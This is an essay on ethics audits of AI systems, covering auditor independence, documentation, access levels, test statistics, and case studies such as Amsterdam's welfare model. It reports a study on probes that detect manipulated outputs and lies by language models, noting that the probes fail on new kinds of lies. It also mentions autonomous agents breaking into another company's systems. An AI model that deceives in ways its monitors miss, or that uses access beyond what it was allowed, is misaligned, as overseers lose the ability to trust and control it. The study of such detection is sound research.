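"Frontier AI Auditing", the January 2026 proposal for auditing the most advanced AI companies, contains the fullest list of safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit, and both sides to use standard terms so that companies cannot shop around for an auditor who accepts weaker ones. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and urgent work on payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Companies could correct factual errors before publication but not influence the conclusions. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would gain from a larger market for audits. This is the kind of tie they want disclosed, though it is not a reason to reject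 their proposals.

Disclosure is the least burdensome safeguard and the weakest. It lets readers discount a report but does not improve it. Standard terms are more burdensome because the parties cannot adapt them. For example, a small charity that wants a two-day check of its chatbot may not be able to afford a contract written for a company like OpenAI.

A cooling-off period removes the temptation to go easy on a future employer. It also keeps experts out of work they are good at, in a field where few people know how the largest systems are built and that knowledge soon goes out of date. An engineer who has to wait two years before auditing may find that the methods she knew are no longer used. Barring her only from auditing her former employer would keep most of the benefit and lose much less expertise.

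Pooled funding comes closest to the Gujarat system. Suppose 50 vendors of hiring tools each paid $20,000 a year into a fund that chose the auditors. Its $1 million a year would buy nine audits at the price of the pymetrics one, so each vendor could expect an audit about every five and a half years. Vendors with a single simple product would complain that they were subsidising larger rivals, and whoever ran the fund would attract lobbying. Unless a law required it, the vendors with the most to hide would presumably not join.

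Accreditation, in which a recognised body confirms that an auditor is competent and follows certain rules, mainly protects buyers who cannot judge an audit's quality. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialisms. Accreditation would do less to correct auditors' financial incentives. Gujarat's pollution auditors already needed state certification, and their reports were still largely false. Expensive accreditation could also exclude the journalists and civil society groups who depend least on companies, unless it applied only to audits that the law requires.

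The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, requires impartiality from firms that certify AI management systems, meaning a company's policies and procedures for handling AI. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that it does not deal with shared models or with who could have altered the evidence. A certifier can meet the standard even if the client pays for the certification. The standard also concerns procedures, so a company could hold a valid certificate while selling a hiring tool that no ethicist had looked at.

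Someone must also check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the PCAOB, the non-profit body that oversees the auditors of US public companies. Brookings is more sceptical of the model because the PCAOB has made little use of its powers and its effect on the market is uncertain. Brookings would also make auditors liable in court, as financial auditors can be if they negligently let fraud pass. This would encourage care, but it could also lead ethics auditors to avoid any judgment that a lawyer could attack and to report only ratios.

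### The case for internal auditors

All these safeguards are for external auditors, who typically join a project late and don't stay long. Internal auditors can read the design documents before anyone writes the code, talk informally with the engineers and return the next month. They can also question whether to build a system at all while the organization might still decide against it.

In the pymetrics audit, Wilson and colleagues found that nothing in the software prevented a data scientist from training a biased model and uploading it without a fairness test. The safeguard was a review by a colleague, who checked each model against a list of more than 100 questions before release. An outside team that visits once can confirm that this review exists, but only insiders can carry it out for hundreds of clients a year.

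The weakness of internal audits is that the company can keep the findings to itself. Amazon's internal review led the company to abandon its biased hiring algorithm, but according to Brookings the public learned of the problem only a few years later, from a Reuters reporter. Until then, applicants whom the tool had marked down would not have known they had reason to complain.

A company can give its internal auditors some of the five powers. The head of internal audit could report to the board instead of to the manager whose product the team examines, serve a fixed term, and have a written right to take unresolved concerns to a regulator. These changes are inexpensive, and their main disadvantage is to managers, who would no longer be able to suppress awkward findings.

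Internal audits also seem to be the norm, at least in written accounts of audits. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and kept the 58 on audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together and with their surroundings. Nearly 75% took an internal approach, and most of the audits had no external, independent auditor. More than half of the documents did not specify an auditor's role, so the reviewers must have inferred some of these classifications. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification.

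These percentages show what researchers imagine when they design an audit, not how often companies hire independent auditors. About two-thirds of the documents propose a method instead of applying one, the search took place in late 2024, and the review covers only one kind of audit. Davis and colleagues suggest a practical reason for using insiders, who hold the data, the model and the authority to change things. They also think this arrangement undermines an audit's legitimacy, because the auditor in effect becomes the auditee.

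Companies can use both internal and outside auditors. Internal auditors could keep a dated list of every concern they raise and what managers did about it, and an outsider whom the company did not choose could read the whole list once a year. The outsider would start with the insiders' knowledge, and managers would know that someone they do not employ would see which concerns they had ignored.

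## Documents, access and tests

An auditor can learn why a company chose one design over another only if someone wrote down the reasons or is willing to explain them. Much of the evidence for an ethics audit therefore comes from records the company keeps while it builds the system.

### An internal audit in five stages

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out an influential procedure for creating audit records. Under this procedure, a company's own auditors follow a product through development and finish the audit before its release.

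| Stage | Main documents | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Ethical review of the intended use; social impact assessment | What is the system for, and whom could it harm? |
| Mapping | Map of the people involved; interview findings; first analysis of possible failures | Who decides what, and what could go wrong? |
| Artifact collection | Checklist of records; datasheets; model cards | Has the team documented its data and model? |
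| Testing | Results of attempts to make the system fail; chart of ethical risks | Which failures happen, and how serious are they? |
| Reflection | Repair plan; design history file; summary report | Should the company release the system, and what must change first? |

Raji and colleagues illustrate the stages of an audit with two invented products, a tool that screens families for child abuse and a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. During scoping, the auditors ask who each system could harm and do little work on the system itself. They consult outside experts and marginalised groups because developers may not notice their own assumptions. A bad screening tool could leave a child in danger or break up a family, while a bad photo booth seems merely annoying.

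During mapping, the auditors interview the developers and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. The photo booth now seems less harmless, because it might never photograph some autistic people, or customers from cultures where people don't smile in formal photographs. The datasheet collected in the next stage adds another concern, because 77.8% of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under. In the testing stage, the auditors try to provoke the failures on their list and rate each by likelihood and severity.

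During reflection, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree on repairs with the engineers. The company might train the smile detector on more varied faces, leave the automatic trigger off unless the customer turns it on, and then release the booth. It might cancel the screening tool. The design history file, an idea borrowed from makers of medical devices, holds all the documents so that someone can later reconstruct the main decisions.

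Because both products are invented, the examples illustrate how the procedure should work but are not evidence that it works. Raji and colleagues also do not specify how close the results for different groups must be before a company may release a product. They hope that ethics can develop thresholds for tolerable risk, as safety engineering has. Until then, auditors should ask managers to set a threshold during scoping.

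### Datasheets, model cards and decision logs

A datasheet describes a dataset, including how it was collected, whether it concerns people and whether the collection went through ethical review. A model card describes a trained model, including its intended uses, its developers' assumptions and its performance for different groups. A decision log records what the team changed, when and ideally why.

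For a hiring tool, the datasheet might show that few of the past applicants were over 50, and the model card might show that the tool is less accurate for that group. The log might show that a manager read both documents in March and approved the release in April. An auditor needs all three documents to establish that the company knew about the problem.

The records an audit needs are often missing. According to *Can AI be Auditable?*, developers tend to regard documentation as slow and optional. The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation and logs for high-risk systems, which include hiring tools. Raji and colleagues allow auditors to write missing records afterwards or have the development team do so. These late records can describe a dataset well enough, but they are weak evidence of why someone made a choice a year earlier.

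### An observer in the lab

Even a careful log seldom includes who influenced a decision or which options the team rejected. Wu (2024), in *Capturing the unobservable in AI development*, proposes an ethnographic audit trail to record this information. A social scientist or ethicist would work in the lab, attend meetings and keep a dated account of how decisions came about.

Wu tried the underlying method from October to December 2023 at a Swiss-Maltese foundation that was building software to summarise diplomatic conferences. The developers had to decide what makes a good summary. A linguist taught them to see a session as questions and answers, and a debater taught them to divide the answers into key points and supporting facts. The foundation's lead reporter mainly wanted to know what was new that year. An auditor reading the code would see the resulting instructions but not whose opinions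 they reflected. An auditor who knew whose opinions had been included could ask whose were missing.

The lab's manager worried that the system's chatbot might present something Donald Trump said while out of office as the official US position. He treated this as a performance problem. Wu points out that it is also an ethical problem, because the error could mislead users, and concludes that every design decision is both technical and ethical. That conclusion is too broad to help an observer, who cannot write up every line of code and has to pick out the decisions that matter.

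The full method is still untested. Wu was a paid intern at the foundation and helped write the summarising software, so some of the observations concern Wu's own work. Wu found that access to the lab's technical work grew with programming skill, which would exclude many ethnographers. An observer would probably be most useful early in a high-stakes project, before people forget the options they rejected.

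### From a claim to its evidence

Auditors can use the claims-arguments-evidence method, which comes from safety engineering, to link a system's documents to a claim that the system is fair. The documents alone do not show whether it is. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) defines a claim as an assertion put forward for general acceptance. A claim that nobody justifies is an assumption. Evidence is the basis for justifying a claim, and an argument links the evidence to the claim.

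Auditors start with a broad claim and work down to statements they can check directly. They can make the claim more precise, split it into parts, or replace it with a similar claim that is easier to assess. Each step needs its own justification, which *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls a side claim. The table shows an example built around the earlier 90% criterion for a hiring tool.

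| Level | Statement | Side claim needed to reach the level above |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The tool treats applicants fairly | |
| Precise claim | Equally qualified applicants have similar chances at any age, and rejected applicants can get a human review | **Fairness requires this, and nothing more, in this setting** |
| Sub-claims | The shortlisting rate for qualified applicants over 50 is at least 90% of the rate for younger ones; a recruiter answers every appeal within ten days | These limits are strict enough |
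| Evidence | The tool shortlisted 216 of 300 qualified older applicants (72%) and 380 of 500 younger ones (76%); a recruiter answered all 40 appeals on time | The records are complete, and the company judged qualifications accurately |

Measurements cannot establish the side claim in bold. Someone who thinks fairness also requires extra help for applicants from poor districts could accept every figure in the table and still reject the main claim. The 90% limit is also partly a moral choice.

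The remaining side claims can be checked. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes objections that undermine the evidence from objections that undercut the inference. If the company had deleted some rejected applications, that would undermine the evidence. If the qualified older applicants were on average much better qualified than the qualified younger ones, similar rates would conceal a disadvantage, and the inference would fail even if the figures were accurate. The sample is also rather small, so although the observed ratio is 95%, the tool's long-run ratio could plausibly be as low as 87%, which is below the limit.

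Vetter and colleagues found the method useful because system owners tended to control how a system's use and its effects on people were described. Asking for verifiable claims forces owners to be specific. For example, the Copenhagen owners' statement that Swedish and English speakers were "well represented" would need a count of calls by language to support it. But the method doesn't settle every factual dispute, since Vetter and colleagues also found opposing claims that were each supported by peer-reviewed research.

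### An argument for overall acceptability

The chain above concerns only fairness. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) proposes a template for arguing that the use of a system is ethically acceptable overall. The template uses a similar notation, in which evidence supports smaller goals and these support a main goal. The main goal is that the people affected "could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy" the system.

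To support it, a team first examines the benefits, the risks of harm and the limits on people's autonomy separately, and records the results for each group. It then assesses whether all three are distributed justly among the groups. Porter and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary robot taxi service in a city centre, and the table adapts part of their example.

| Group | Benefits | Risks | Limits on autonomy |
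|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Easier, perhaps cheaper travel | Injury; loss of privacy | The taxi may pick up strangers they would rather avoid |
| Pedestrians | Safer streets; cleaner air | Injury; cameras film them | They cannot opt out |
| Human taxi drivers | None | Loss of work | They may have no say in the decision |

The service is ruled out as it stands because the taxi drivers' row shows only risks, and no group may bear only risks. The city could offer the drivers retraining or other work. The team would then check whether the service worsens existing inequalities, for example by making affordable transport harder for poorer residents to reach. Finally, specialists and representatives of the affected groups would look for a distribution they can all endorse, going back and forth between their intuitions, ethical principles and practical facts.

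This procedure would help auditors notice that large benefits for passengers do not compensate the drivers, which a single total of harms and benefits would hide. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet specified how to measure many of the benefits, harms and limits on autonomy. Someone must also decide which objections are reasonable. The notation does not distinguish a taxi company that objects only because it will lose customers, which might be unreasonable, from a driver who objects to losing her livelihood, which might be reasonable. To stop the most powerful participants from dominating the discussion, Porter and colleagues suggest that an independent person, such as an ethicist, keep it focused on a result that everyone could accept.

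### Three kinds of access

The evidence at the bottom of such an argument depends on what the auditors can see.

| Access | What auditors can see | Ethical questions it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Do equally qualified groups get different results? Does a chatbot give dangerous advice? |
| White-box | The model's internals, including its intermediate calculations | Which facts about a person raise the score? Did the model really produce the answer that the company reported? |
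| Outside-the-box | Training data, design records and other surrounding material | Did people agree to the use of their data? Why did the company build the tool this way? Did it know about a fault? |

Some authors add grey-box access for cases in between, such as seeing a model's raw score as well as its decision.

Auditors need outside-the-box access even when they have white-box access. An auditor could know every number in a model without knowing whether patients had consented to the use of their records. For many ethical questions, the material surrounding the model is the most useful evidence. With the US health algorithm, a single design document showing that the model predicted cost would have pointed auditors to the problem, whereas outsiders needed data on patients' illnesses to find it. Design records mostly show intentions, though, so auditors still have to test what the system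 does.

### How much access, data and compute

Researchers disagree about whether black-box access is enough for a serious audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published on 25 November, tested what more access gains an auditor and whether other resources can replace it. They simulated auditors by training small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks. For each task they varied three resources:

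- access, from the model's output alone to its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output
- data, meaning the number of queries or transcripts
- compute, measured by the number of adjustable values (parameters) in the probe

| Task | Systems audited | Data | Size of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 parameters |
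| Detect when a developer reports the model's answer to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 parameters |
| Detect lies by a language model | 4 models: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

On the fairness task, data and compute mattered most. Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, on a scale where 0.10 is a gap of ten percentage points. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which makes sense because the gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor can already see. The benefit of compute may be partly a product of the method, since a real auditor could subtract one average from the other without training a probe.

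Detecting manipulated answers depended mainly on how much access the probe had to the model. Goyal and colleagues measured detection by the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.50, however much data or compute they had. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Extra data stopped helping much after about 100 queries per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

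The lie detection task used transcripts in which some models had instructions to deceive. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised probes' scores by an average of 0.13 on the same kind of scale, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Making the probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma, whose lies were easier to detect from the text alone.

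These detectors performed much worse on new kinds of lies. With all the data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on others. When a model lied by choosing a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, the scores for Llama and Mistral were close to chance. More training data often made performance on new lies slightly worse, perhaps because the detectors learned details specific to the first kind. An auditor relying on such a detector could therefore wrongly report, with great confidence, that a chatbot was honest.

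The study by Goyal and colleagues is better evidence about which resources matter for which questions than about how much of each a real audit needs. Two of the three tasks used small classifiers trained on artificial data. The published charts show the best of 64 runs on the test data, a better result than an auditor with one attempt could expect. The study also did not vary outside-the-box access, so its results don't show how far design records could replace access to a model.

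### What a clean test proves

Auditors with enough queries may find no failures at all. Suppose they test a hiring tool on 300 independent cases and it handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher rate would make a clean result even less likely, so the auditors can give about 1% as a 95% upper bound. For n cases without a failure, the general formula is

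upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3 divided by n. The result is compatible with a tool that never fails, but also with one that fails about 500 of 50,000 applicants a year.

If only 60 of the 300 cases concern applicants with disabilities, the upper bound on the failure rate for that group is about 5%. The auditors would need 299 clean cases from that group to bring the bound below 1%. An audit can therefore support a strong statement about applicants in general but a much weaker one about the people most at risk. Auditors should report both bounds, since "no failures in any group" suggests that the evidence is equally strong for every group.

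The calculation assumes that the test cases are independent and represent the cases the tool will meet. If the auditors made 300 résumés by changing ten names on each of 30 originals, and all versions of an original succeed or fail together, they have only 30 independent cases and an upper bound of about 10%. The cases are unrepresentative if the vendor picked them, or if they come from applicants for office jobs and the employer now uses the tool to hire drivers. Cases chosen because they look difficult help auditors find faults, but they do not give a failure rate for ordinary applicants. A system may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. A clean result covers only what the auditors counted as a failure.

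### Evidence that numbers miss

Interviews can reveal what the measures leave out. Raji and colleagues advise auditors to talk to a range of people close to development and to look for the values behind the chosen metrics. Employees may give the answers their managers want, so auditors should also speak to people who have left. They should ask about particular events, because a question like "Tell me about the last score you disagreed with" is harder to answer with a slogan than "Do you exercise independent judgement?"

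Auditors can then watch people use the system. Suppose a manager says that recruiters often overrule the hiring tool, but the log shows that they did so in only 3 of 2,000 cases. The log alone can't explain why, but an auditor who sits beside a recruiter might see that accepting a score takes one click, while overruling it requires a written explanation and a second signature. Even if the tool is accurate, recruiters may be providing little real oversight. Recruiters may also behave better while someone is watching, so the auditor should compare what happens during these visits with the logs from other weeks.

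Complaints are useful because they come from people whom the auditors might not have thought to include. A rejected applicant might report that the video interview timed out while she was using a screen reader, and the auditors could then test for that fault. One confirmed complaint shows that a problem exists, but the number of complaints is poor evidence of how common it is. If one wronged applicant in 50 complains, six complaints represent 300 people, but auditors rarely know what proportion complain. There may be no complaints only because applicants did not know a computer had rejected them.

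### Trade secrets and privacy

Companies have real reasons to limit access. Goyal and colleagues note that even people who can only send queries to a model have worked out some of its characteristics, extracted training data and trained imitations of it. Training data and logs may also contain private information about people who never agreed to let an auditor read it.

Secrecy can keep auditors from seeing what they need. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

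A better compromise is to match the auditors' access to the question they have to answer. If they are measuring a simple fairness gap, the company could keep its model secret and allow many more queries, but this would not work for detecting manipulated answers. For some kinds of lie detection, the company might reveal only the hidden layer nearest the output.

Auditors can inspect sensitive material on the company's premises without taking copies. Vetter and colleagues advise agreeing on non-disclosure terms and publication limits before an assessment starts. Such an agreement could protect the code and still let auditors publish their findings. Evaluators who work inside the company can see more, but working closely with its staff may make them less independent.

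To protect personal data, the company could replace names with codes, or run the auditors' program on its own records and return only the totals. The auditors would need to check some original records to make sure the company had run the program on all of them. Small groups are the hardest to protect, because a table showing that the tool rejected three of four wheelchair users might identify them. The auditors could examine those four cases privately and publish only the type of fault they found.

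If the company still refuses access, the auditors should report which question they could not answer and what access they requested. Readers learn much more from "We could not determine whether applicants consented, because the company withheld the consent records" than from a report that leaves out consent.

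## What follows from a passed audit

When a system passes an audit, the auditee usually wants to tell people that it is acceptable to use the system. A hospital might put up a poster saying "Our triage software has passed an independent ethics audit." A patient who reads this and stops worrying has drawn a conclusion that needs four premises:

1. The audit's criteria cover everything that matters morally about the use.
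2. The evidence shows that the system meets the criteria.
3. The system in use will resemble the one the auditors examined.
4. A use that meets the criteria is permissible.

A clean report supports the second premise and usually little else, so the patient has to supply the other three. Someone who is 90% sure of each premise, and whose doubts are unrelated, should be only about 66% sure that all four are true (0.9⁴). If a premise is false, the pass is not a good enough reason to think the use is right, but the use may still be right.

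### Harms that no criterion covers

The first premise is least plausible for systems whose effects are slow or spread across a whole society. Birhane and colleagues give the examples of the chilling effect of surveillance and the concentration of power in a few companies. They think people who want to change such effects will probably need moral or rights-based arguments as well as audits.

An employer might use software that scans staff messages for leaked secrets. Auditors could confirm that it rarely accuses anyone wrongly, treats different groups alike and deletes messages on time, but they would have no record of the messages that employees decided not to send, perhaps about joining a union. Interviews might help a little, but people who have been watched for years may no longer notice what they avoid saying.

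Other harms arise only when many organisations do the same thing. If three employers in a town use unrelated hiring tools, and each tool wrongly rejects 5% of qualified applicants, about one qualified applicant in 8,000 will be turned away by all three. If the employers buy the same tool, they may all turn away the same 5%, or one in 20. An auditor examining any one employer would find a 5% wrongful rejection rate in both cases.

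As a partial remedy, Birhane and colleagues recommend "ecosystem audits", which examine the communities and institutions around a system, often through interviews and workshops. Only about 15 of the 341 academic audit studies they collected were ecosystem audits. Such an audit can describe a society-wide harm, but it is hard to define a pass or decide which company should repair the damage.

Audit criteria can also omit matters closer to the system, such as whether the theory behind a hiring tool is sound. How much an omission matters depends on the system. The effects that the criteria leave out are probably minor for software that sorts a hospital's invoices, but they could be the main objection to software that watches or ranks a whole population.

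### DNA software that met its standard

The second premise can fail because a criterion is so vague that almost any evidence satisfies it. A study shows how this happens with software that US crime laboratories use to interpret samples containing several people's DNA. An analyst enters the sample, a suspect's profile and an estimate of how many people contributed, and the software returns a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means that the sample is 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed to it as if someone else did. The criteria for such software are technical, but a false match could help convict an innocent person.

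Each laboratory must test the software before using it on real cases, partly to find out which kinds of sample it handles reliably. ASB 018, a standard published in 2020, sets out what the tests must include. In two federal cases, courts excluded results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested.

In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a laboratory could follow this standard and still defeat its purpose. They analysed the five test reports in a public repository, which total more than 280 pages. The reports came from four laboratories and concerned versions of STRmix, one of the two leading programs. Jin treated every action that followed the word "shall" as a requirement, generally read unclear wording as permissively as possible, and searched each report for a passage that could satisfy each requirement. The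 team then inferred the standard's aims from its text and factsheet and compared them with what the laboratories had done.

All five reports could count as compliant, yet they fell short of the standard's aims at every stage from scope to communication.

| Aim of the standard | What the laboratories did |
|---|---|
| Test the software together with its users | Two of the four entered the true number of contributors, which an analyst in a real case has to estimate |
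| Define acceptable performance in advance | Maryland's police laboratory found false negative rates of up to 16% and called the performance "as expected", without having stated an expectation |
| Judge whether failures are acceptable | New York's laboratory wrote that its false positives were "not a failure of STRmix" |
| Restrict use to suitable samples | None used the failures to set limits by type of sample |
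| Let outsiders check the results | Reports often described samples as "varying", without giving ranges |

The problem in the first row has serious consequences. In New York's 2021 tests, analysts underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 samples containing DNA from five people, and the report linked several missed matches to such errors. A laboratory that enters the true number of contributors cannot discover this problem.

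Jin and colleagues trace the gaps to the standard's wording. Laboratories must "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of wrong estimates, but the standard does not specify what either involves. It also requires "sufficient" studies without defining the word. To check whether repeated runs gave similar results, one laboratory used a single four-person sample, and another used eight samples of different kinds.

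The study has limits. Three of the reports predate the standard, and only the Maryland report includes a claim of compliance. The permissive reading shows what the standard allows, but an inspector might require more. Jin and colleagues expect about 100 such reports to exist, so the five may not be typical. Two of the authors also often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this software. Still, a few reports are enough to show that the wording permits weak tests, and at least one court has treated compliance as a reason to admit the evidence.

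In an ethics audit, a company could easily meet the criterion "Consider the needs of disabled applicants" by mentioning them once in a meeting. A better criterion would specify who tests the tool with disabled applicants, how well it must work for them, and what the company must do if it fails.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had good evidence about its welfare model before launch, but the results changed once the city used it on live applications. The model, Smart Check, was meant to decide which welfare applications to investigate. An investigation can involve bank records and unannounced home visits, and the city finds nothing wrong in more than half of its investigations into new applications. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of faulty applications.

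Amsterdam took unusual care in developing its welfare AI. The developers chose a type of model whose scores people can explain, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The city also carried out data protection and human rights impact assessments, according to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Algorithm Register, a Dutch government database.

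The main opposition came from the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates. Its objections led the developers to drop some variables, including age. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the project, arguing that it was disproportionate to process so much personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The developers then tested the model on recent applications, with no consequences for the applicants. They measured fairness by the share of all people in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which analyses data the city released, gives these shares as 17.7% for people without Dutch nationality and 13.7% for Dutch nationals. The developers responded by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted for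 more and others for less, and tested the model again. The table shows who was more likely to be wrongly flagged.

| | By nationality | By gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, without the model | Dutch nationals | Women |
| First model, tested before use | Non-Dutch nationals, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, tested before use | Neither | Men, much as before |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch nationals | Women, by 22% |

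Because of the results in the third row, the city ran a pilot in 2023, in which the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications. The model's errors now fell mainly on the opposite groups from before. Lighthouse Reports also found that the pilot mostly led to more investigations, and that the model was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

Part of the explanation is that the training data did not resemble ordinary applications. More than half of the past cases in it had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants. The threshold was therefore probably too low, and the city could have raised it. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though some of it may have been chance. If men and women had applied in equal numbers and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% gap would mean that it wrongly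 flagged about 80 men and 98 women. A gap at least that large would occur about 15% of the time even if the model treated both alike.

The city's account is more favourable. According to its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports gives figures for its account, but it had to rely on totals the city calculated, and the city could not fully reproduce its earlier results. On either account, the tests before launch had not established how the model would treat people in use.

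In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not be sure of preventing unintended discrimination. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The pilot was still useful because it was short and the city monitored the results, which let officials check the third premise before deciding whether to make the model permanent.

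### A fair system for killing people

"A Mulching Proposal" by Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin (2019) challenges the fourth premise, that meeting the criteria makes a use permissible. It is a satire in the tradition of Jonathan Swift, who suggested that poor Irish families sell their children as food. An imaginary company uses an algorithm to select old people and turn them into nutritious slurry, to relieve both hunger and the ageing of the population. With apparent seriousness, Keyes, Hutson and Durbin assess the system for fairness, accountability and transparency, and improve it on all three. The revised system still kills people, but it selects them more evenly, and they can challenge the decision and learn how the system works.

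Facial recognition is a less extreme case. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) recounts how Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found in 2018 that three products were less accurate at classifying the gender of faces that were both darker and more feminine. Two years later, a follow-up found no significant differences between groups in those products. Some critics had never wanted the products to be more accurate, because they expected the police to use them mostly in minority neighbourhoods. The researchers who ran the follow-up themselves warned that a system that passes an audit is not necessarily good.

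Defenders of auditing can reply that a good ethics auditor asks what a system is for before measuring how fairly it works. An auditor who asked this about the mulching system would end the audit at the outset. On this view, the satire discredits only audits with narrow criteria, and the fault lies in the first premise, because the criteria left out killing.

The reply is correct about the satire, and it gives auditors a good reason to begin with purpose. But it saves the fourth premise only by making the audit depend on moral argument. If one of the criteria is that the purpose must justify the use, then a pass does imply that the use is permissible, but auditors can't reach that verdict from the error rates and appeal procedures they have checked. Geiger and colleagues make a similar point about coins. Statisticians can test whether a coin is fair and whether someone tosses it fairly, but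 those tests can't show whether it is fair to decide an issue by tossing a coin.

The purposes auditors usually meet are also much harder to judge than killing people. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, thought Smart Check was "fundamentally a bad idea" even though the city had used every recommended safeguard. He questioned whether a government may use data on people's past behaviour to judge what they will do, and asked why the city didn't instead look for people entitled to benefits who had not applied. City officials thought better-targeted checks would spare honest applicants. Both positions are reasonable. An auditor could report whether the city had answered de Zwart and consulted the people affected, but an elected council has a better claim to decide whether to profile welfare applicants. Amsterdam's council learned of the pilot only in the month it was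 due to start.

### Criterion audits

Auditors can also make the inference safer by claiming less. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) propose the "criterion audit", in which an independent outsider determines whether a system meets the requirements of a particular law or standard. All the authors list an affiliation with BABL AI, a firm that has carried out such audits under New York City's law on hiring tools.

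A criterion audit has four main features:

- The criteria are standardised and public, so readers can see what the auditors checked.
- The aim is limited to compliance with, or assurance against, one stated set of norms.
- The auditors have standardised training and accreditation, and follow professional rules.
- The auditee or auditor publishes at least the main results.

Each criterion must be precise enough for auditors to reach an unambiguous opinion, which would rule out much of the wording in the DNA standard. This rule also creates a temptation to drop whatever is hard to make precise, which would strengthen the second premise and weaken the first.

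Auditors can test the system themselves or verify tests that the auditee has run. Testing it themselves gives better protection against rubber-stamping. Lam and colleagues nevertheless base their procedure on verification, partly because it is more efficient and partly because auditors who run the tests may be poor judges of their own work. That is a fair point, but verification gives the auditee more control over the evidence. Auditors could reduce this risk by repeating a few randomly chosen tests.

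This approach is modelled on the financial audit, whose readers mostly know how little a pass covers. A clean opinion means that a company's accounts follow the accounting rules, not that the company is well run or its shares are a good buy. People who read about a passed ethics audit seldom know its limits, partly because the word "ethics" suggests a judgement of the whole system.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

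Accountants also state how much confidence their work justifies. They distinguish two levels, which the table applies to a hiring tool.

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Interviews, document review, checks for odd figures | The same, plus detailed tests of records and procedures |
| Form of conclusion | "Nothing came to our attention that suggests the tool breaks the 90% rule" | "In our opinion, the tool met the 90% rule in all important respects" |
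| Remaining risk of a wrong conclusion | Higher, but low enough for the conclusion to be useful | Low, but not zero |

In a limited assurance conclusion, the auditor reports that nothing came to their attention to suggest a problem, and this cautious wording is easy to misread. An auditor who looked at almost nothing could truthfully report the same, so readers can learn little from the conclusion without a description of the work behind it. Reasonable assurance is the higher level, despite its modest name, but it is not a guarantee either.

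Birhane and colleagues note that Britain's data protection regulator rates the organisations it audits as giving high, reasonable, limited or very limited assurance. A low rating from the regulator reflects poorly on the organisation. Accountants use "limited" differently, to describe how much work the auditor did, and a well-run company may choose limited assurance to save money.

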